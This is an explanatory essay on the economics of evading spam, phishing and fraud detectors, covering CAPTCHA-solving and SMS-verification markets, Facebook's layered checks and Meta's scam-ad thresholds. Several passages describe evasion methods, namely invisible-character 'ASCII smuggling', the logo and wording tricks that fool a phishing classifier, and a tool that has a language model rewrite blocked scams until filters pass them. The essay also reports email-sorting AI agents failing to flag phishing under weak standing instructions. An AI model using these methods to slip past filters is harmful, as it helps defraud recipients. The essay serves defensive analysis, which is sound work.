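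### A thousand puzzles for a dollar

Websites often use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard for software, to block automated programs. Attackers can get past them by paying people to solve the puzzles. In 2010, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight services that sold such solutions in *Re: CAPTCHAs*. They sent each service a puzzle from a popular website every five minutes for up to four months.

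The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Seven of the eight got 86% to 90% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Competition had pushed solvers' wages down from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as $0.50, as employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to poorer countries in Asia.

More expensive services weren't reliably more accurate. One that charged $6.50 per thousand got 20% of its answers wrong, the worst result of the eight, while one that charged $1 got 12% wrong. The more expensive service was built into a popular spamming program, so its customers may not have compared prices.

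Software to solve the puzzles was rarely worth developing at the time. Motoyama and colleagues consider a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of puzzles. With human labour at $0.50 per thousand puzzles, the program would need to solve 20 million to pay for itself. Websites could usually change their puzzles before it had solved that many.

CAPTCHA solving has since become cheaper. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found seven services charging $0.10 to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and cited research showing that AI solvers now rival human workers. In their tests, the services largely defeated the puzzle-based defences, with a 100% success rate. The services averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3, a Google product that scores visitors in the background without showing a puzzle.

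If a service charges $1 per thousand attempts, including failures, a 23% success rate raises the price to $4.35 per thousand successes, which is still less than half a cent each. The bigger obstacle is obtaining a browser and account that the system trusts. Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt once an automated program had both. They also found version 3 on 67% of the sites that used one of the four leading systems, so the price of solving a puzzle is now a poor measure of the cost of getting into many websites.

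The size of the CAPTCHA-solving market is uncertain. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that puts its annual revenue between $4.8 million and $128.1 million.

An attacker can also use a general-purpose AI model that understands images. *COGNITION* (December 2025) estimates that such models solved many kinds of puzzle for less than 10 cents per success, while six harder kinds cost 10 to 100 times as much. It concludes that the harder kinds are too expensive for these models to solve on a large scale. Ten cents per success is $100 per thousand, 20 times the highest price that the solving services charged. A designer who considers only general-purpose models could therefore overestimate what an attacker has to pay.

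### The price of a fake account

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone to check that the number is real. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes, so a buyer can open accounts without owning any phones. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' prices and stock for more than 500 platforms in every country. Its creators identified 17 vendors and shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and keep the other six in reserve.

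*Science* published an analysis of the first year's data in December 2025. The average prices below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country | Average price of one SMS verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

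A verification costs 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. Many of the same platforms operate in both countries, so differences in the platforms' defences probably don't explain much of the gap. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

Prices also vary between platforms, from an average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp, which Meta owns. WhatsApp shows users' phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in one country can be used in another without most people noticing. The higher price for WhatsApp may therefore reflect buyers' need for local numbers more than how well WhatsApp detects fake accounts.

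Higher demand can raise prices even if a platform's defences stay the same. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because political campaigns were buying accounts. Vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. They recover its cost from the most popular ones and can then sell verifications for the others cheaply, so a platform with low prices may still have strong defences.

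Advertised prices also don't account for failed verifications. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the average US price of $0.26, without refunds, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, because platforms can often recognise virtual numbers, which are cheap to buy in bulk, but find it much harder to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

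Passing phone verification only opens an account, and the cost per message depends on how many messages the account sends before the platform deletes it. A $0.26 account deleted after one message costs 26 cents per message, while one that lasts for 1,000 messages costs 0.026 cents per message. The index doesn't track how long accounts last, so it measures the cost of passing the phone check, not the overall strength of a platform's defences.

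Designers can learn more from changes in price than from price levels. If a platform introduces a stricter check and the price for that platform rises while prices for other platforms in the same country stay the same, the check probably caused the rise. Governments can use the index in a similar way. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and University of Cambridge researchers say the index could track the law's effect once it is in force.

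### How language models change the calculation

A language model can write a different phishing email for each victim, using details from the person's social media posts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that generating one such email costs between $0.002 and $0.004.

Having a language model write a million individual emails would cost $2,000 to $4,000, while a million of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails brought in less than $8. A seller of cheap pills would do better to have the model write a few versions and send each to many people. Individual emails are cheap enough for targeted attacks, and they make sense when a successful attack brings in much more money, such as by giving access to a bank account.

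Suppose a successful phishing attack earns $1,000, and a person paid $6 an hour takes ten minutes to write each email, so writing costs $1 per email. If finding the victim, sending the email and collecting the money cost another $0.10 per email on average, the attack breaks even when about 1 email in 900 succeeds. If a model writes each email for $0.004 instead, the attack breaks even at about 1 in 9,600. Writing is now 250 times cheaper, but the total cost has fallen only about tenfold because the other steps still cost $0.10 per email.

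Profit also depends on the yield. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites figures showing that between about 9% and 20% of people fall for phishing emails in controlled simulations. Someone who falls for a real phishing email may still not lose money, because a bank may stop the payment or the victim may realise the mistake in time. The range is a baseline and doesn't measure how much a language model improves on it.

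Cheaper writing can make an attack profitable even if the yield stays the same. Suppose 10% of recipients respond and 1 in 100 of those loses $1,000, so each email earns the attacker $1 on average. With the costs in the previous example, the attacker loses $0.10 on an email written by a person and makes about $0.90 on one written by a model. If the model also doubled the response rate, the profit would rise to about $1.90. A designer can therefore expect more AI-written emails even without proof that they are more persuasive.

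AI agents now read and sort some people's email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested how well such agents recognise phishing and found that, with some standing instructions, they failed more than 97% of the time. The researchers searched for instructions that would make the agents fail, so this rate is a worst case. But if thousands of customers used an agent with the same weak instructions, an attacker who found one email that worked could send it to all of them.

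## What operators of deployed detectors have seen and what practitioners report

Researchers can estimate from market prices which attacks criminals can afford, but they need records from working detectors to learn which ones criminals use. Those records are much harder to get than price lists. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, gave two inside accounts. One describes how Facebook fights spam, and the other examines a month of doubtful cases from a commercial phishing detector.

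### Facebook's four layers

Research on spam filters usually assumes a single classifier that reads a message and immediately blocks or allows it. Facebook instead puts each action through four layers of checks:

1. The automation layer looks for signs that a script or bot is acting instead of a person. It covers visitors who haven't logged in as well as account holders, and it stops attackers who submit many test inputs in a short time.
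2. The access layer checks whether whoever is posting obtained permission to do so legitimately. It looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer examines behaviour, such as how fast an account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity, hate speech or gun sales.

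Content comes last because the other layers can stop spam regardless of its wording. A single spam post earns very little, so professional spammers have to post far more than ordinary users. Suppose each post earns 1 cent. A phone verification on Meta's platforms costs $0.08 on average, so an account has to last for 8 posts to break even. If Facebook removes it after 5, the spammer loses 3 cents, however well the posts are worded.

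A spammer who imitated an ordinary user's pace would be harder to detect but would earn little for the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues expect such spammers to be rare and think it is acceptable for the activity layer to miss them. If the first three layers work, most of the remaining violations come from real people acting on a small scale. Someone who types hate speech by hand from their own account behaves normally apart from what they write, so only a content classifier can catch them.

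A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A separate part of the system decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait, and the same post can get different responses. The layers also share information. For example, Facebook may lower the posting limit of an account that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block.

Suppose a detector has four layers, and a spammer has five possible changes to try against each, only one of which works. A spammer who knew which layer had blocked each attempt could fix one layer at a time and would need at most 20 attempts. If they know only that a post failed, they may have to try all 625 combinations.

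Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much spam each layer stops or how many honest users it blocks. They also warn that complicated systems aren't always hard to evade. In a 2020 malware-detection contest, the winning defence combined known malware signatures, machine learning and a check for people probing the detector. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all their samples past it and every other detector by embedding each malicious program in another file.

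### A hundred evasive phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for real attacks on classifiers. The database held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, but only 2 matched "evasion" and only 6 matched "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company that sells a phishing detector.

The detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare pages visually and look for login forms. Together they score how likely a page is to be phishing. The system acts automatically on clear scores and sends uncertain cases to human analysts, whose decisions help improve it.

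In July 2022 the detector screened hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those involving the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, it gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The pages they discarded were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a site's new logo.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
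|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name in an image, and phishers have been doing this for decades. None of the tricks requires knowing how the detector works.

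Researchers who study evasion often use gradients instead. A gradient shows how a model's score responds to a small change in each part of the input, so an attacker who can calculate it knows which changes will lower the score fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues saw little sign of gradient use in the 100 pages. They concede that they can't prove how any page was made, because an educated guess and a calculated change can look alike. They have released screenshots of all 100 so other researchers can judge.

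### Pages the analysts never saw

The 100 pages come from cases in which the detector was unsure. A phishing page that fooled it completely was never sent to an analyst, so it couldn't appear in the sample. If a phisher had done as well against this detector as the top teams did in the 2021 evasion contest, their pages would probably not have appeared in the analysts' queue.

If analysts see only the pages a detector is uncertain about, sophisticated attacks could look much rarer than they are. Suppose phishers make 900 pages with simple tricks and 100 with an optimised method. If the detector is uncertain about 10% of the simple pages and 1% of the optimised ones, analysts see 90 simple pages and 1 optimised page. Optimised pages are then about 1% of what analysts see but 10% of the total.

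The researchers also chose the pages by eye, so they may have missed some that were altered with gradient methods, which usually aim for changes too small for people to notice. Their study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly work, but weak evidence that optimised attacks are rare.

It also can't give a designer the share of disguised messages needed to choose between two filters. The 100 evasive pages were about 2% of the uncertain pages reviewed, and nobody knows the share of evasive pages among those the detector confidently blocked or allowed.

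### What practitioners know and worry about

Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or respond to attacks on them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes 15 interviews at European start-ups. Most participants didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, and many confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security.

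Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Two were poisoning attacks, and in one of them workers who felt threatened by automation sabotaged the labels on training data. The other three were evasion, but two of those were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were deliberate. In the third, job seekers sent spam to improve their chances. In answer to another question, one practitioner described users who tested comments on spam and abuse filters and told others what got through.

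Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* and found three main reasons why so few companies defend against these attacks. Employers gave practitioners little motivation or training, practitioners couldn't assess their own risk, and their organisations put other goals first.

The newest academic survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with security education (p = 0.017) or security work experience (p = 0.035) were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the study's six comparisons.

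Larger industry surveys cover broader topics. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) says that 63% of the 536 IT and security professionals in the 2026 SANS AI Survey reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false alarms and failures to spot new threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

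These surveys measure what practitioners know, fear and prioritise, not how often attacks happen. A bank that notices one evasion in a billion payments and a start-up that notices one in a hundred would both answer "yes" to Grosse and colleagues' question. People also can't report attacks they didn't notice, so successful evasions are missing from their answers, as they are from the phishing sample. If practitioners can't assess their own risk, their lack of concern is weak evidence of how large that risk is.

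### How many tries an outsider gets

Practitioners can answer questions about their own systems more reliably. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 of them how much access outsiders had to their models and data. To calculate gradients directly, an attacker normally needs to both submit inputs and obtain the model itself. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could do both, while 34.6% described one where outsiders could attempt attacks that don't require access to the model.

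They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

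About 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries. Lowd and Meek's search for innocent words, which typically took 9,000 to 25,000 test messages, would have been possible on at most 24% of them. Laboratory tests that give the attacker thousands of queries therefore exaggerate the danger to many systems, but not to the 16% with no query limit.

Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on these settings, because a company can easily change them. Attackers may also find means of access that practitioners don't know about. For example, an email provider might say that outsiders can't query its spam filter, but a spammer can open an account and send test messages to that account.

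### Whether to prepare for the strongest attacker

In July 2022, security experts argued on Twitter about how much these attacks matter. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, had written that they were not its first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, pointed out that detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He thought calculating a change that fools a classifier took little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern in common. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published methods within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, and that the criminals would then have to rewrite their tool.

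Battista Biggio, whose tests of spam filters and biometric systems are described earlier, replied that research on these attacks makes attackers' work harder and can expose blind spots. He said its aim had never been to defeat a complete antivirus product, but it had shown that some designs, such as classifiers that learn from a file's raw bytes, are much less secure than people assumed.

Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were partly right but were talking about different attackers. Sophos worries about criminals who attack on a large scale, while researchers often imagine an attacker who makes a few subtle attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that companies can reasonably deal with common threats first, and that researchers should also test defences against attackers with limited knowledge. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also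 covers more than the model, including the design of the whole system and managers' decisions about which risks to accept.

One of the paper's reviewers thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker knows only what they can learn by submitting inputs and seeing the results, but objected to defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what they are. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defences against attackers with perfect knowledge would be better, but thought it unfair to reject a useful defence for not meeting that standard.

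Those who want to prepare for the strongest attacker also argue that sophisticated methods get cheaper, but similar predictions have been wrong before. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a classifier. The incident database and the surveys contain no evidence that this happened.

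### An old trick that spread overnight

In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, a 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Kochavi and Wolstencroft describe how phishers use invisible characters to hide words from email filters. If a phisher puts one in the middle of "funding", the recipient still sees the whole word, but a filter may read "fun" and "ding".

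Microsoft's detections of the trick rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). They reached 2.5 million within another four days and fell sharply in mid-May, according to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling*. The counts cover only messages that Microsoft recognised, so they don't show how many fooled a filter. The fall in May could mean that phishers gave up or changed the trick enough to avoid detection.

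Inserting a character costs almost nothing and takes no knowledge of a filter's internals, as Apruzzese and colleagues would expect. But the trick had been public for more than two years as a way to hide instructions to AI models, so a filter that couldn't handle it was safe only until phishers thought of using it. A designer who tested only against tricks that were common in January would have given little weight to this one, which became 60 times as common in a day.

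### Trial and error for sale

Criminals can now buy software that searches for ways past spam filters. TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* describes TheMailer, a tool that sellers have advertised on a criminal forum since March 2026 for $3,000 to $6,000. It sends test messages and checks where they arrive. If one lands in the spam folder, a language model rewrites it and the tool tries again. It also sorts recipients by email provider so it can write different versions for Gmail and Microsoft. A phisher who makes $1,000 from each victim would need three to cover the price of the cheapest licence.

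Varonis, the security company that found TheMailer, has also described SpamGPT, a tool that shows users live results and whose sellers promise delivery to the inbox. Most of what is known about both tools comes from screenshots and their sellers' advertisements. Researchers haven't published how many criminals use them or how often the rewriting works.

TheMailer optimises its messages without calculating a gradient or knowing anything about a filter's parameters. A designer would miss this kind of attack by testing a filter only on a fixed list of known tricks, and would overestimate it by assuming that attackers know every parameter. A more realistic test would let a simulated attacker keep rewriting a message and see only whether each version reached the inbox.

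Other evidence suggests that criminals already vary their messages automatically. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much malicious email comes from language models. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that the figure for spam was 51%, and describes signs of A/B testing, in which attackers send different versions of a message to see which works best. The security company Huntress found no two identical lures in hundreds of phishing incidents, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Axios adds that criminals generally can't afford the most advanced AI systems, but rewriting an email doesn't require one.

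These findings weaken part of Berlin's argument, because language models have made varied messages cheap to produce. Attacks still share some patterns, though. In 2025, 76% of the web addresses that began an infection appeared only once among the customers of Cofense, another security company, so a list of known addresses would have been little use against them. But 94% relied on infrastructure that Cofense had seen before, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). A detector that checks the infrastructure behind an address can therefore catch many attacks that would get past one checking only the address or the wording.

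Tools for hire let one skilled developer equip many unskilled criminals, so a designer can't judge the threat by what a typical phisher could build. But those criminals depend on the developer. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Phishing linked to the service fell by 92% from its earlier average, and no single rival replaced it on the same scale in the next quarter, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Some of its customers may have moved to smaller services, which the 92% figure wouldn't show.

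## How the operator's own incentives set the threshold

After a detector flags a likely scammer, the operator still has to decide whether to act. A bank that lets a fraud through may have to repay the victim, but a platform that sells advertising collects money from the scammer. Each operator sets its threshold for acting according to its own gains and losses, which can differ widely from its users'.

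### Suspected scammers who could keep advertising

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing a series by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham about internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about $1.28 per thousand ads shown.

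Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win ad auctions, a policy Meta called "penalty bids". In the first half of 2025, Meta also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit covered revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake.

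Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

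Fewer user reports may mean fewer scams, but people also stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages. Removal counts are also hard to interpret, since they rise when scammers post more ads as well as when enforcement improves. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't easily compare Meta with its rivals.

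Facebook's enforcement depended on more than what its layers of checks could detect. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced ads for scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

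### What a 95% threshold implies

The threshold formula gives the ratio of the two error costs. If Meta's scores are accurate probabilities and it chose the threshold that minimises its own costs, then

C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss) = 0.95, so C_fa = 19 × C_miss

Wrongly banning an honest advertiser would therefore cost Meta 19 times as much as missing a scammer.

The ratio can be this high because a missed scammer also pays for ads. Suppose every advertiser brings in $1,900, and a scammer costs Meta $2,000 in complaints, lost users and legal risk. Banning an honest advertiser then costs Meta $1,900, while missing a scammer costs a net $100. If a scammer cost Meta less than $1,900, Meta would make money by keeping even advertisers it was certain were scammers.

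Now suppose the scammer also takes $3,600 from victims. The threshold falls as Meta counts more of that loss as its own.

| Share of victims' losses counted | Cost of a missed scammer | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 95% |
| Half | $1,900 | 50% |
| All | $3,700 | 34% |

An honest advertiser also loses business when Meta bans it. If that loss is another $1,900, counting everyone's losses gives a threshold of about 51%.

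The real threshold may not reflect such a calculation. If only 80% of the advertisers with a score of 95% are scammers, the implied cost ratio is 4, not 19. The formula also assumes that the alternative to a ban is to do nothing, but Meta's alternative was to charge the advertiser more. Meta also allowed some advertisers more strikes than others. It blocked small advertisers for promoting financial fraud only after flagging them at least eight times, while some of its biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

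The revenue limit fits the formula even less well. An operator minimising its costs would judge each ban separately, but a limit on total lost revenue can prevent worthwhile bans. The $135 million limit was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from scam ads that carried higher legal risk. Even a perfect classifier could not have removed a larger share of that revenue without exceeding the limit, unless other ads replaced the lost revenue.

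Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) against Meta alleges that the company can raise the 95% threshold to meet revenue targets. The county has not yet proved this. The complaint also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta prioritized avoiding mistaken removals over safety, which could explain a high threshold even if revenue targets played no part.

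### Penalty bids as a price on attack

Penalty bids raise the cost of an attack without blocking it. Suppose the winner of an ad auction pays just enough to beat the next bidder, who offers $1.20 per thousand displays. If an advertiser suspected of an attack has to beat that offer by 50%, its price rises from about $1.20 to $1.80.

A scammer who takes in $1.50 per thousand displays used to make $0.30 and now loses $0.30, so they leave. One who takes in $5 still makes $3.20 and stays. Penalty bids therefore drive out the least profitable scams and leave the most profitable ones in business, which may be those that take the most from each victim. They also drive out honest advertisers with thin margins whom the system wrongly suspects. If each suspect in a group has a 60% chance of being a scammer, about 4 in 10 of those paying the penalty are honest.

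Meta can gain whether the scammer stays or leaves. If the scammer stays, Meta collects an extra $0.60 per thousand displays. If the scammer leaves, Meta sells the space to the next bidder, perhaps for $1.10, losing $0.10 in revenue but avoiding the complaints and legal risk the scammer would have caused. In this example, total revenue rises if more than 1 scammer in 7 stays.

Stone said that tests after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue for Meta. This is evidence against the idea that penalty bids were simply a way to earn more from scams, although the higher prices made up for some of the lost revenue.

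Santa Clara County objects that Meta could simply reject ads it considers likely scams. It also argues that scammers' bids push up prices for honest advertisers. Rejecting every suspected advertiser would stop the scammers who keep advertising despite penalty bids, but it would also shut out honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected and can afford the penalty.

Scammers may also be able to avoid the penalty by changing accounts. A Reuters reporter bought access to ad accounts through resellers for $30 or less each. In the example, a $30 account that attracts no suspicion saves the scammer $0.60 per thousand displays, so it pays for itself after 50,000 displays. A heavier penalty makes switching worthwhile after fewer displays.

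### Fines for each missed scam

Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in penalties over scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the legally riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. An operator has little reason to stop one more scam if the fine doesn't depend on how many get through.

Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and the company rushed to verify advertisers' identities. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96%, but that figure covers only one type of scam and also reflects other measures, such as Taiwan's AI system for scanning ads. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it.

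When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. This moved some of the harm elsewhere, so a fall in scams in one country can overstate the worldwide benefit. Thailand planned to require identity checks for advertisers from November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*.

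Operators can also adapt to the tests regulators use. Japanese officials searched Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone said this was not misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. The removals were an improvement, but regulators could no longer use the search results to judge how common scams were among ads nobody had searched for.

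### Lawsuits over scam ads

In the US, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for content that other people provide. If a court allows a case to proceed despite this protection, victims' losses can become part of what the platform pays when its classifier misses fraud.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 didn't justify dismissing *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by victims of a share scam. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tools had helped create the ads (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). In a related case, the judge held that Section 230 did cover Meta's algorithmic promotion of ads. Goldman reports that the plaintiffs in both cases lost anyway (*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

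Other investors have had the same difficulty. In June a California judge dismissed a proposed class action because federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that two more suits, over losses of nearly $30 million, failed on similar grounds in July. A suit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness appeared in fake investment ads, has got further, and the two sides are now gathering evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

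If courts accept the argument about ad tools, a platform could reduce its liability by withholding the tools from advertisers it suspects of fraud while still selling them ads. The reporter who tested Meta's system advertised weekly returns of 10%, and Meta's AI offered ten new versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Consumer groups and public authorities have sued Meta over its statements about fighting scams. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April, Santa Clara County in May, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Rhode Island wants penalties, compensation for consumers and the profits Meta allegedly made unlawfully, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. Meta calls the state's suit unfounded. Meta's *Defendant's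 Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asks a court to dismiss the Consumer Federation's case, partly on the grounds that Meta had told users its enforcement "isn't perfect". All three suits draw on the Reuters reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

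A rule that makes banks refund scam victims can greatly lower the threshold at which a bank stops a transfer. Suppose stopping an honest £1,000 transfer costs the bank £10, and missing a scam of the same size costs it £10 in complaints. Without refunds, the bank should stop a transfer only if the probability of fraud is above 50%. If it has to refund half the money, the cost of a miss rises to £510 and the threshold falls to just under 2%. Among transfers just above that threshold, the bank stops around 50 honest ones for every scam.

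This threshold may be too low, because customers also bear some of the cost of false alarms. If each false alarm costs the customer £40 in delay and trouble, the threshold that accounts for everyone's costs is about 5%. Making banks pay for missed scams but not for customers' wasted time can therefore lead them to block too many payments.

In the first year, victims of APP fraud got back £173 million, or 88% of the money lost in covered claims, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. About 188,000 of the 269,000 claims reported were eligible, according to The Paypers' *UK banks pay GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims*.

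The consultancy Frontier Economics reviewed the refund rule for the UK payments regulator and estimated that the rule had reduced the number of scams by nearly 35,000 a year, Ramsey reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The consultancy found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the most before the rule, which is what stronger incentives would produce, but unusually high rates often fall even without a new policy.

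News reports also say that losses fell by £73 million a year, but the fall in fraud may account for only part of that sum. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* quotes a passage that describes the £73 million as the net benefit to consumers from better refunds and less fraud combined.

By contrast, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded a 19% rise in losses from these scams in 2025 and a further 22% rise, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the payment happens. UK Finance also includes some payments that the refund rule doesn't cover. Fraud could also have risen for other reasons, and it might have risen more without the rule. None of these figures include the number of honest payments that banks delayed or blocked, so the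 effect on false alarms remains unknown.

The payments regulator plans to consult on making banks' decisions more consistent. The government intends to merge it into the Financial Conduct Authority, but the payments regulator's head doesn't expect this before 2027, according to City AM's *Payments watchdog won't be abolished 'any earlier than 2027'*.

Banks want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of scams, since 58% of UK scam cases in the first half of 2026 began online. Meta has estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Britain and Europe could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year it earned worldwide from higher-risk scam ads.

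The European Union has moved part of the way towards such liability. In November 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules that would let a bank that refunds a victim recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Mondaq's *Payment Services And Payment Systems In 2026* still treated the package as work in progress, and there is no measured effect on fraud yet. The rules would make it more expensive for a platform to ignore a warning, but wouldn't penalise it for scams that nobody had reported.

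## Building the adversary's costs into a design

After deciding whose losses to count, an operator must still decide what to change. It can move the threshold, but an adversary blocked from using one method may switch to another. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want every threat model to include both the attacker's and the defender's costs.

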